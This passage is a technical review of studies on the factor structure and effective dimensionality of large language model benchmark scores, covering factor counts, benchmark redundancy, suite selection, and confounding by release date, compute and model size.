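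Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 entries from Hugging Face's leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, which left 591. Nine of their 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so the tests were less varied than 12 separate exams would be. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73, and three of the MMLU tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more.

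Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities under a general one, but that model had no interpretable solution. Parallel analysis, which they note picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases, suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, as in the four-test example. They chose a model with a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of very similar tests to share variance beyond these factors. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

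Most of the remaining 34% must reflect lasting differences between models that the general factor doesn't capture. The tests' median reliability, a measure of how consistently a test's questions rank the models, was 0.97, so random error accounts for only about 3% of a typical test's variance.

*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan et al., 2024) used PCA for a different purpose. It reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers and used these to predict results on other tasks, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. For this to work, the components have to carry information, but they don't each have to represent a distinct ability. Kearns argues that the main component is largely a proxy for model size.

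### Recent studies

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks. Using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, they kept eight factors and rotated them with varimax. With the help of language models, they gave the factors names such as "domain QA" and "grad-level reasoning".

The eight factors were stable in some respects. When Maimon and colleagues refitted the factor model without a random 30% of the AI models, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees (90 degrees would mean no relation to the originals). But models from the same family can be among both those removed and those kept, which makes the factors look more stable than they would be in a new sample. Some of the factors are also weak. The task most strongly associated with "social and ethical judgment" had a loading of 0.38, so it shared only about 14% of its variance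 with the factor.

Some factors may partly reflect how the tasks were scored. Maimon and colleagues observed that tasks often grouped by format, with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks on some factors and free-text tasks on others. One AI model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the free-text answers, so biases in its grading could have made those scores rise and fall together.

The factor names can also be misleading. Pythia-Chat-7B, a small and fairly old model, shared the top of the "grad-level reasoning" ranking with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A high score on a varimax factor can mean that a model does well on that factor's tasks relative to its other results, even if its raw scores are modest.

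In a separate analysis of models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, Maimon and colleagues kept six factors. The sixth had a larger eigenvalue than random data would produce, but its loadings were weak and had no clear theme. The fifth and sixth factors each changed direction by more than 70 degrees between subsets of models. A factor can therefore pass the comparison with random data and still be too unstable to interpret.

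*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) has the largest recent sample, with Artificial Analysis's scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond. These loadings imply that the first principal component takes about 7.7 of the 10 units of variance, one per benchmark. In ordinary parallel analysis, a second component would have needed more than half of the remaining 2.3 units to beat chance. The result is therefore good evidence for a strong general factor but weak evidence against smaller ones.

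Haznitrama and colleagues also built a new benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three psychological tests. The model completes patterns in Raven's matrices, searches boxes for hidden tokens in a memory task, and works out a card-sorting rule that changes without notice. Across ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97.

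Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard average, with a very wide confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.7. GPT-5 solved 28% of these puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro 40%, while Qwen3-VL, a model with public weights, solved 49%. People average 81%. Though uncertain, the low correlation suggests that visual reasoning varies partly independently of the skills behind the standard average. The ten benchmarks in the factor analysis are nearly all text-based, so they could not have revealed a separate visual factor.

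### Why the studies find one, three or eight factors

| Study | Models | Tests | How the number of factors was chosen | Factors | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% for the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 | At least 85% together |
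| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |

**The models sampled.** Suppose the analyst in the four-test example keeps only models of similar general ability, and that this removes half the variance of every test, all of it variance that the four tests share. The correlations fall to 0.6 within subjects and 0.2 across them. The first component then explains only 50% of the variance, and the second eigenvalue rises from 0.6 to 1.2, so Kaiser's rule gives two factors for the same four tests.

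Differences in training can also create factors. Burnell and colleagues' sample included both models that were instruction-tuned and models that were not. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor but −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. That contrast would be much smaller in a sample of only instruction-tuned models, such as Maimon and colleagues'.

The factors an analysis finds depend on its mix of tasks, because a factor can appear only if several tests share it. Burnell and colleagues had four tasks that directly measured text prediction or grammar, and these formed their language-modelling factor. The ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis include no such tasks. Nearly identical tests can also add a factor of their own or strengthen an existing one, as the three MMLU tests with correlations of 0.98 or more probably did in Ilić and Gignac's study.

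Kaiser's rule for deciding how many factors to keep can retain many weak ones in a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. Ordinary parallel analysis, another way to decide, can miss real factors when a general factor is strong. Varimax rotation then spreads any general factor across the factors that were kept. Nobody can tell how much of the gap between eight factors and one comes from these choices without analysing the same table both ways.

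**Scoring by question or by benchmark.** Averaging many questions reduces noise, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have 100 questions each, and any two questions correlate at 0.10 if they come from the same benchmark and 0.08 if they don't. The benchmarks' total scores then correlate at 0.73. In a PCA, the first component explains 87% of the variance in the two totals but only 9% of the variance in the 200 separate questions. The second eigenvalue is 0.27 for the totals and 2.9 for the questions, so Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, gives one factor for the totals and two for the questions.

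*CogBattery* (2026) shows how much scoring choices can affect the number of dimensions found. It analysed how 54 language models performed on tasks adapted from human psychology. Both versions of parallel analysis kept two dimensions, and averaging the models within each family did not change this. With 12 key measures instead, parallel analysis kept only one dimension.

### Which conclusions survive

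In every study of standard benchmarks, most tests correlate positively and one dimension is much larger than the rest. This holds even for Burnell and colleagues, whose largest factor took only 33%. If *k* tests have a mean correlation of *r*, the first principal component must take at least this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The minimum share is about 58% for Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks and 75% for Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests. The loadings in Haznitrama and colleagues' study imply about 77%. Measured this way, the results of the studies that reported three factors and one factor are much closer than those counts suggest. But the first component took only 39% in *CogBattery*, whose tasks were chosen to test different mental abilities.

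The evidence also supports smaller factors beyond the general one. Ilić and Gignac needed a second factor to fit their data. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning but worse text prediction. A single score per model therefore leaves out real differences.

The number and names of these smaller factors differ between studies. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, loaded at 0.96 on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor. In Maimon and colleagues' study, its highest loading was 0.46, on a factor they named for specialised knowledge, and it loaded at 0.39 on one for precision. A claim that AI has exactly eight skills, or only one, describes a particular table of scores and the method used to analyse it.

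These results don't settle how frontier models, the most capable at a given date, differ from one another. All the studies include models with a wide range of ability, which strengthens the general factor. The smaller factors could account for most of the differences among leading models of similar ability, but there are too few such models for a factor analysis to show this.

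## Counting how many separate measurements the benchmarks make

At least three formulas appear to give a single number for how many separate measurements a table of 17 benchmarks contains. Their results for the same scores differ widely because each formula is for a different question.

Suppose that there are *k* benchmarks and that every pair correlates at ρ. The effective sample size is the number of independent results whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones:

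$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Effective dimensionality is the number of directions in which the scores vary, with small directions counting for less than large ones. It comes from the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of the principal components:

$$ED = \frac{(\sum\lambda)^2}{\sum\lambda^2}$$

It is 1 if one component has all the variance and *k* if every component has the same amount.

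The third formula, Spearman–Brown, dates from 1910. Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes when they lengthen it. It gives the share of the variance in the average score that comes from what the tests have in common:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The table applies all three to 17 benchmarks that correlate at 0.73, the median in Epoch AI's data.

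| Formula | Question | 17 benchmarks | Unlimited benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | How many independent results would give an equally precise average? | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Effective dimensionality | In how many directions do the scores vary? | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Spearman–Brown | How much of the variance in the average comes from what the benchmarks share? | 0.98 | 1 |

The first and last results follow from the same arithmetic, although the first makes the 17 benchmarks look almost worthless and the last makes them look nearly perfect. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, with 0.73 from a shared factor and 0.27 from something specific to that benchmark. Averaging 17 scores leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the specific part by 17, so the average has a variance of 0.73 + 0.016, or about 0.746. The shared factor accounts for 98% of that. But the average of 17 independent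 scores would have a variance of only 0.059, and a variance of 0.746 is equivalent to averaging just 1.3 independent scores.

The 17 benchmarks therefore measure one shared factor very well but provide very little evidence about abilities outside it. Four benchmarks would be enough to rank models on that factor with a reliability of 0.92.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

The formula for effective sample size needs an accurate estimate of the correlation between the benchmarks' errors, not their scores, because scores that rise together through ability can still be independent evidence of it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on their precision "tend to be remarkably low". When errors correlate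 at 0.3, for example, no number of sources is worth more than 3.3 independent ones.

Researchers can measure error correlations directly when they know the right answers, as they often do when AI models judge other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to the errors of nine judges from seven model families and found them worth about two independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) did the same for 21 judges, whose errors correlated at 0.36 on average, and found them worth 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a judge from a new family added more than another from a family already on the panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives the precision of a plain average only if every source has the same error variance. Benchmarks rarely meet that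 condition, because some have 100 questions and others 10,000.

Nobody can observe a model's true ability directly, so for benchmarks we have to use the correlation between scores in place of the correlation between errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) makes the same substitution for judges. The judges' scores correlated at 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which implies that even an unlimited panel would provide only as much evidence as 2.0 or 1.4 independent judges, respectively. But judges also agree when they are all correct, so these limits may be too low.

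An invented example shows how much the substitution can matter. Suppose the shared variance of 0.73 is 0.60 from ability and 0.13 from a shared flaw, such as generous test settings for some models. Errors then make up 0.40 of each score's variance and correlate at about 0.33. The 17 benchmarks provide as much evidence about ability as 2.7 independent ones, rather than 1.3. Ability makes up 80% of the variance in the average score, rather than the 98% that Spearman–Brown suggests, and adding more benchmarks with the same flaw could not raise this above 82%. Without a shared flaw, all 17 would count as independent evidence. A score correlation of 0.73 is therefore compatible with anything from 1.3 to 17 independent pieces of evidence about ability.

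### Effective dimensionality of real benchmarks

Effective dimensionality only describes how the scores vary, so it doesn't depend on separating ability from error. Sha and Zhao calculated it for 22 benchmarks and suites. The six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard had an effective dimensionality of 1.7 across 4,576 models, and between 1.5 and 2.2 in seven subsets of those models. MMLU-Pro's 14 subject scores had an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. They correlated at 0.95 on average, so they are close to one measurement repeated 14 times.

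A suite for a narrower field can be somewhat more varied. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) covers 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills robots need, such as judging distances and pointing at objects. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.49, and the first principal component explained 55% of the variance, which implies an effective dimensionality of at most about 3.

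The highest values in Sha and Zhao's study came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks that models either pass or fail. One version had an effective dimensionality of 29 across 153 models. Random noise and pass/fail scoring both increase this number, so 29 is not a count of the skills the benchmark measures.

#### Comparing with chance

If every result were a coin flip, the tasks would have almost nothing in common and the scores would vary in a great many directions. For a random table of *T* tasks and *N* models, Sha and Zhao give an approximate effective dimensionality of

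$$\frac{TN}{T+N}$$

This is 135 for BigCodeBench. The observed value of 29 is far lower, so the results are clearly not random. But a value between 1 and 135 could come from many real skills or from a few skills plus a lot of luck.

Sha and Zhao shuffled each task's passes and fails among the models to find out how many components were larger than chance would produce. Shuffling keeps the task's pass rate but removes any connection with other tasks. This is a version of parallel analysis that uses shuffled real results instead of simulated ones. After 100 shuffles, only eight of the real components exceeded the 95th percentile of their shuffled counterparts. The first was 12 times as large as chance would produce, but the eighth was only 3% larger than chance would produce.

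Sha and Zhao then randomly split the models into two halves, 50 times, and checked whether the same components appeared in both. The first component matched well, with an average correlation of 0.86, and the second matched moderately, at 0.69. The correlations for the third and later components were below 0.5. They conclude that two or three dimensions are reproducible, although these figures support two better than three.

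The 29 and the 8 are on different scales because effective dimensionality weights components by their size, while the shuffling test counts every component above the threshold equally. Still, a benchmark with only two or three reproducible dimensions provides much less varied evidence than the raw figure suggests.

#### The bias from pass/fail scoring

Pass/fail results understate how closely two tasks are related. Suppose success on two tasks depends on the same ability and involves no luck, but half of all models pass the first and only the best tenth pass the second. The tasks measure the same ability, yet their results correlate at only 0.33. A large set of such tasks, with difficulties spread evenly from trivial to impossible, would have an effective dimensionality of 2.5 even though they all measure one ability.

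Luck on individual tasks adds to this. Sha and Zhao simulated pass/fail tables with between 1 and 20 underlying abilities and found that effective dimensionality overstated the true number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. The same bias appears in real data. When Sha and Zhao converted the leaderboard's six scores to pass or fail, effective dimensionality rose from 1.7 to 2.7 with a 30% cutoff and to 3.0 with a 40% cutoff.

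A tetrachoric correlation partly corrects the bias. It estimates how strongly two continuous abilities would have to correlate to produce the observed passes and fails, assuming both are normally distributed. The correction roughly halves the counts, from 29 to about 16 for BigCodeBench and from 7.9 to about 4 for the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Effective dimensionality also depends on how finely the analyst divides the benchmark and how many models the analyst includes. MMLU-Pro has an effective dimensionality of 1.1 when divided by subject. Divided by question, it has 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with 118. Cutting BigCodeBench from 153 models to 10 lowers its value from 29 to 7. The ranking of benchmarks by effective dimensionality was much more stable than the values, and it stayed the same when Sha and Zhao reduced six benchmarks to the same number of tasks and models.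 The measure is therefore more useful for comparing similar tables of results than for counting abilities.

### Are the best models more varied?

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated effective dimensionality for all the models in each of four tables, and again for the top half by average score. In three of the tables it was much higher for the top half. Wang interprets this to mean that a general factor dominates the full range of models, and that other dimensions become visible among the best ones. The result does not by itself show that strong models are more varied than weak ones.

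Selecting the top half of models could by itself produce the same pattern. The selected models span a narrower range of general ability, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks, as in the earlier example of two mathematics and two coding tests. A selected model that did badly on one benchmark must also have done well on others to reach the top half, which lowers the correlations further.

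The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that a single factor gives every pair of benchmarks the same correlation and that scores follow a normal distribution. With all models included, Wang's table of 12 benchmarks had an effective dimensionality of 2.1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.65. Keeping only the top half of models removes 64% of the variance in the average score, which lowers the correlation to 0.39 and raises the effective dimensionality to 4.5. Wang found 4.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 5.2. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for each set.

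| Scores | Benchmarks | All models | Top half | Expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | 6 | 1.9 (458 models) | 2.9 (229) | 3.5 |
| Both versions of the leaderboard | 12 | 2.1 (295) | 4.8 (148) | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 (37) | 4.7 (19) | 5.2 |

The observed increases are about as large as selection would produce, or smaller. This also holds at stricter cutoffs. For the top fifth of models on the 12 benchmarks, selection alone would give an effective dimensionality of about 7, while Wang found 4.9. These predictions are rough because real benchmarks don't all correlate equally, but the data show no sign that better models are more varied.

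Most of the effect comes from the narrower range of ability. If an analyst could select the top half by true general ability instead of average score, effective dimensionality would still rise to about 4.3. A narrower range also increases the share of variance that is random error. In the 12-benchmark example, selection removes 43% of each benchmark's variance but almost none of its random error. If random error made up 10% of the variance among all models, it would make up about 18% in the top half.

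Wang's comparisons with chance leave most of the extra dimensionality uncertain. Among all models, only one component exceeded chance in each of the 6- and 12-benchmark tables. Among the top half of models, two did in the 12-benchmark table and none did in LiveBench, where the observed dimensionality of 4.7 is close to the 5.1 that Sha and Zhao's formula gives for a random table of that size. Near-copies of the same model were not the main cause of the high values, since keeping one model per family lowered the 12-benchmark figure only from 4.8 to 4.3.

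Comparing equally large groups at different levels of ability is fairer than comparing the top half with everyone. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's 4,576 models by average score and calculated effective dimensionality in successive groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 in the weakest group to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 in the strongest. They suggest that the strongest models come from developers with different approaches to training. That may be true, but the weakest models were at least as varied by this measure. The groups may also differ in their range of ability and number of near-copies. The leaderboard covers downloadable models, so its strongest models are not necessarily frontier models.

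The fourth table suggests that a wider choice of benchmarks provides more separate measurements. Using Epoch AI's data, Wang got an effective dimensionality of 7.1 for 49 models on 31 benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, images, writing and other areas. This is far below 31, and it may be too high because Wang filled empty cells with averages, which usually weakens correlations. Without filling, the largest usable table had only 4 benchmarks and 32 models. Effective dimensionality fell to 5.7 for the top half of the models, but that half contained only 25 models, and chance correlations are larger in small samples. Wang calls the estimate "indicative, not definitive".

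Selection still matters to someone choosing between the best models, even if those models are no more varied than others. Specific strengths and weaknesses account for more of the differences between them, so ranking them by average score is less informative and a benchmark close to the intended use is more valuable.

### Finding the benchmark that adds the most

Removing a benchmark and recalculating effective dimensionality shows how much that benchmark contributes. On the six-score leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that removing IFEval changed effective dimensionality by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark. IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions, such as a word limit. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the result by less than 0.02, because BBH ranks the models in almost the same order.

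A benchmark can do well on this test because its scores are noisy. Adding a column of random numbers to the leaderboard would raise its effective dimensionality by 0.50, more than IFEval contributes. An analyst therefore needs to check that a benchmark's scores are reliable before treating it as a source of new information.

The Spearman–Brown formula can also estimate a single benchmark's reliability. The analyst splits the benchmark's questions into two random halves, correlates the models' scores on them, and applies the formula with *k* = 2. If the halves correlate at 0.8, the full benchmark has a reliability of 0.89. Subtracting the share of its variance that the other benchmarks predict from this reliability leaves the share that is both reliable and distinct. In this example, that share is 59% if the other benchmarks predict 30% of the variance, and 9% if they predict 80%.

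Navasardyan and Davtyan measured how well each of their 12 benchmarks could be predicted from the other 11, using models that they had left out of the calculation. The predictable share ranged from 73% for Where2Place, a pointing test, to 32% for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs. They caution that a low share can mean noise instead of distinct information. RealWorldQA has 765 questions, so chance in which questions were included accounts for only about 4% of the variance in its scores. Up to 64% of the variance could therefore be distinct information. Some of this probably reflects differences in test settings, since some scores came from developers and others from Navasardyan and Davtyan's own runs. Predictions based on only 42 models are also imprecise, which makes a benchmark look more distinct than it is.

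Overlap between benchmarks affects model rankings as well as the number of separate measurements. Navasardyan and Davtyan found two pairs of benchmarks that ranked models very similarly, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. When they merged each pair into a single column before averaging, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o, which was relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places when pointing was counted only once.

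### Choosing a small suite

How much a benchmark adds depends on which others are already in the suite. The usual way to account for this is greedy selection, which starts with an empty suite, adds the benchmark that improves it most, recalculates what each remaining benchmark would add, and repeats until the budget runs out or the gains become small.

In the earlier example of two mathematics and two coding tests, the correlations are 0.8 within a subject and 0.6 across subjects. An analyst could score a suite by finding how much of each test's variance is predicted by its closest match in the suite, then averaging over all four tests. A suite of any one test scores 59%. Adding the second mathematics test to the first raises the score to 68%, while adding a coding test instead raises it to 82%. Greedy selection therefore picks one test from each subject.

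This way of scoring a suite is called facility location. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) recommends it because it uses little more than pairwise correlations and shows which chosen benchmark represents each omitted one. Under this score, greedy selection always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the score of the best possible suite of the same size, and in practice it often does much better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used greedy selection to choose five benchmarks for predicting the rest of their table, and an exhaustive search among the cheaper benchmarks improved the result only slightly.

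They also found that most benchmarks can be predicted from one other well-chosen benchmark. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because their table has 133 benchmarks, some with scores for as few as eight models. With eight models, the best match among 132 unrelated benchmarks would typically have a correlation of about 0.85, positive or negative. A match needs testing on new models before anyone relies on it.

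Wang used greedy selection to choose among the 12 leaderboard benchmarks, using only the top half of models. Seven benchmarks captured 90% of the variance. When Wang repeated the selection on 500 random resamples of the models, only MuSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU were each among the top seven more than 90% of the time. Wang suggests keeping these four permanently and rotating the others.

Greedy selection did much better than random selection only for very small suites. With two benchmarks, the greedy choice agreed with the full ranking at 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.53 for an average random pair. With seven, random suites did slightly better (0.79 against 0.77). Across 200 random suites of six benchmarks, how much variance a suite captured was almost unrelated to how well it reproduced the overall ranking.

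Results can depend heavily on how the analyst defines an improvement. For each benchmark, Navasardyan and Davtyan multiplied the share of variance that the suite did not yet predict by the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the models' scores are. Four of the 12 benchmarks accounted for 78.5% of the total. But the Gini coefficient compares the spread of scores with their average, so it favours benchmarks with low scores. RefSpatial-Bench, a pointing test with an average of 30%, had the highest coefficient at 0.34, and CV-Bench, with an average of 82%, had the lowest at 0.04. If they had counted wrong answers instead of right ones, the coefficients would have been about 0.15 for RefSpatial-Bench and 0.17 for CV-Bench, reversing their order.

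Selecting tasks for high effective dimensionality is even riskier, because noise raises it. Sha and Zhao chose 50 BigCodeBench tasks this way and got an effective dimensionality of 37.8, compared with 4.2 for tasks chosen at random. Their formula gives 37.7 for a table of random results with 50 tasks and 153 models. The chosen tasks were not pure noise, since they still ranked models much as the full benchmark did, but this measure could not distinguish them from random results.

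A small suite saves money, but it has the same gaps as the benchmarks it came from and gives up useful repetition. Wang points out that redundant benchmarks protect against models that do well on one test without being better in general. For example, if a developer trained a model specifically for BBH, its score there might rise without the usual rise on MMLU-Pro, and only someone who still ran both would notice.

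## Testing whether time, compute or developer effort explains the shared factor

The general factor in benchmark scores could come from one broad ability, but anything else that raises many scores at once would produce the same pattern. Newer models usually have more training compute (the total calculation used in training) and more developer effort behind them. Either could make scores rise together on benchmarks that have nothing else in common.

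### Why rising series correlate

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate, using yearly figures for England and Wales from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and they correlated at 0.95, according to *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016). *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) quotes Yule as calling the correlation "simply sheer nonsense".

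Yule got similar results from random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Two independent walks often correlate strongly because each tends to drift away from its starting point and stay away. The correlation between two long walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and making the walks longer doesn't reduce it. For 500 separate pairs of unrelated observations, the standard deviation would be 0.04. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds the same problem with a measure that also detects curved relationships, and *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) extends the analysis to rank correlations, which many benchmark studies use.

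The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold described the equivalent problem for regression in 1974. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates it by regressing one random walk on another, independent one. The fit can look good and the slope can look statistically significant, even though the true slope is zero. The usual significance test assumes that every observation adds new information, but each point on a random walk mostly repeats the one before.

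Benchmark records behave in much the same way, because developers build new models on what they learned from old ones. Two record curves could therefore correlate at 0.9 even if separate teams using separate methods had produced them. The improvements would still be real, just as church marriages and deaths really did become less common in Yule's data, but the correlation would provide little evidence that a single ability was behind both curves.

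One way to deal with shared trends is to regress each benchmark's scores on release date and correlate the residuals, which show how far each model scored above or below what is usual for its date. This works well if progress is steady, but if it accumulates in random steps, the residuals can still drift together by chance.

Comparing only models released within a few months of each other avoids assumptions about the shape of the trend, but it leaves few models, with a narrow range of ability.

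An analyst can also test whether unexpectedly large gains on one benchmark coincide with unexpectedly large gains on others. The analyst takes each model's gain over the same developer's previous model, subtracts the usual gain for the time between them, and correlates the remainders across benchmarks. This avoids Yule's problem, because the steps of two independent random walks are unrelated even when their levels correlate. But the gains are noisy, because each includes the errors of two scores. If chance makes up 10% of the variance in scores, and the variance of true gains is a quarter that of true scores, then chance makes up 47% of the variance in measured gains. Even if two benchmarks' true gains matched perfectly, their measured gains would then correlate at only 0.53.

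### What remains after removing release date

Krakauer removed a linear time trend from the scores of 19 models on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Release date accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Removing the trend cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% and raised effective dimensionality from 1.23 to 1.61. The residuals were positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with a mean correlation of 0.71.

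The fall from 90% to 77% makes release date look less important than it is, because the 77% is a share of a much smaller total. If date explains a share *a* of each benchmark's variance, and the residuals correlate at *r*′, the original correlation is

$$r = a + (1-a)\,r'$$

A first component that explains 90% of the variance implies a mean correlation of about 0.87. With residuals that correlate at 0.71, *a* is about 0.55. Date therefore accounts for 0.55 of the 0.87 correlation, or nearly two thirds. The first component of the residuals explains only about 35% of the original variance (77% of the remaining 45%).

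Release date is a proxy for better data, algorithms and training, so removing its effect also removes real progress that may have a single source. But a straight-line trend misses periods when progress on all benchmarks sped up or slowed down together. Developers also often release large and small models on the same day, and the larger ones tend to do better on everything. Both effects leave a correlation in the residuals that need not come from one ability.

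*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using Artificial Analysis's July 2026 scores for 96 configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Release date explained about half the variance in the first of three factors. Removing the effect of release date cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With only one configuration per model, the fall was 24 points. Parallel analysis, a method for choosing how many factors to keep, retained only one factor both before and after the adjustment, so the data don't clearly support the three-factor model behind these shares.

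For 58 of the configurations, Zhu also knew the training compute. Removing date alone lowered the first factor's share of the variance by 16.5 points, while removing both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because later models are also larger. This would explain why compute adds little, but not why the drop gets smaller, since two predictors together always remove at least as much variance as one. The drop is probably smaller because a factor's share can rise while the total variance shrinks, so the share is a poor measure of how much a variable explains.

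Zhu's prediction test avoids that difficulty. It predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use for models left out of the fit. Release date and scale explained 46% of the variance in these scores, while a model's average on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%. A model's other results therefore contain much information that its release date and scale do not. Using three factors instead of the average raised the figure to 81%, but the average did better than the three factors with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

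### Did the factor weaken with reasoning models?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then weakened as developers specialised and released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence comes from separate analyses of four release periods, using four of the five benchmarks above, excluding GPQA Diamond.

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
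|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance, so we can learn almost nothing from the last row. The two middle periods allow a better comparison, because each has seven models and all five benchmarks. Between them, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to a fall in the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.71. But for any one pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size between two groups of seven models is smaller than its standard error. Averaging the ten pairs doesn't reduce that error much, because they all involve the same models.

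Krakauer argues that a time trend can't explain the decline because each period is so short. But the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one about six months, so the earlier models could differ more in ability. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so the later models' scores could differ less on the easier tests. Either change could lower the correlations even if the models hadn't specialised.

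A test for a sudden change in the factor's strength gave a p-value of 0.004. Krakauer cautions that the test compares successive sets of models that are almost identical, so the p-value can't be interpreted in the usual way. Krakauer also describes effective dimensionality rising to 1.9 on the five benchmarks, but this conflicts with the paper's eigenvalues for all 19 models, which give 1.23. A second component did not exceed chance in any of Krakauer's seven comparisons with shuffled data.

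Zhu's later and larger sample, from a time when reasoning models were common, had a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and its first principal component explained 79% of the variance. The sample covers different benchmarks and a wider range of models, so it can't be used to measure a decline, but it shows that the general factor remained strong well after reasoning models arrived.

### Model size, compute and training

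Kearns tested whether model size explains the shared factor, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BBH. Parameter count explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After controlling for parameter count, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, size accounts for about 0.31 of the original 0.64, or nearly half.

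Kearns also compared a standard factor analysis with a new model that includes size and stretches the score scale with a version of the logit that allows for guessing. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance in the standard analysis, while two large factors explained 41% and 36% in the new model. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But when Kearns stretched the scale without including size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, so the change of scale appears to account for almost all of the split.

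The split also doesn't rule out a general factor. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate. Model size predicted 38% of the variance in one of the two large factors and 55% in the other, so models that do well on one will often do well on the other. Kearns notes that the study is observational and can't establish causes.

Parameter count is in any case a poor measure of what went into a model. A common estimate of training compute is

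$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 15 times as much compute to train on 15 trillion tokens as on one trillion, but its parameter count is the same. Parameter count also leaves out the quality of the data and any reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Fine-tuned copies of one base model, for example, differ in training but not in size.

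*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems between the earliest and latest dates in its data. Larger models kept a clearer advantage on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Controlling for size therefore affects benchmarks differently, and its effect changes over time.

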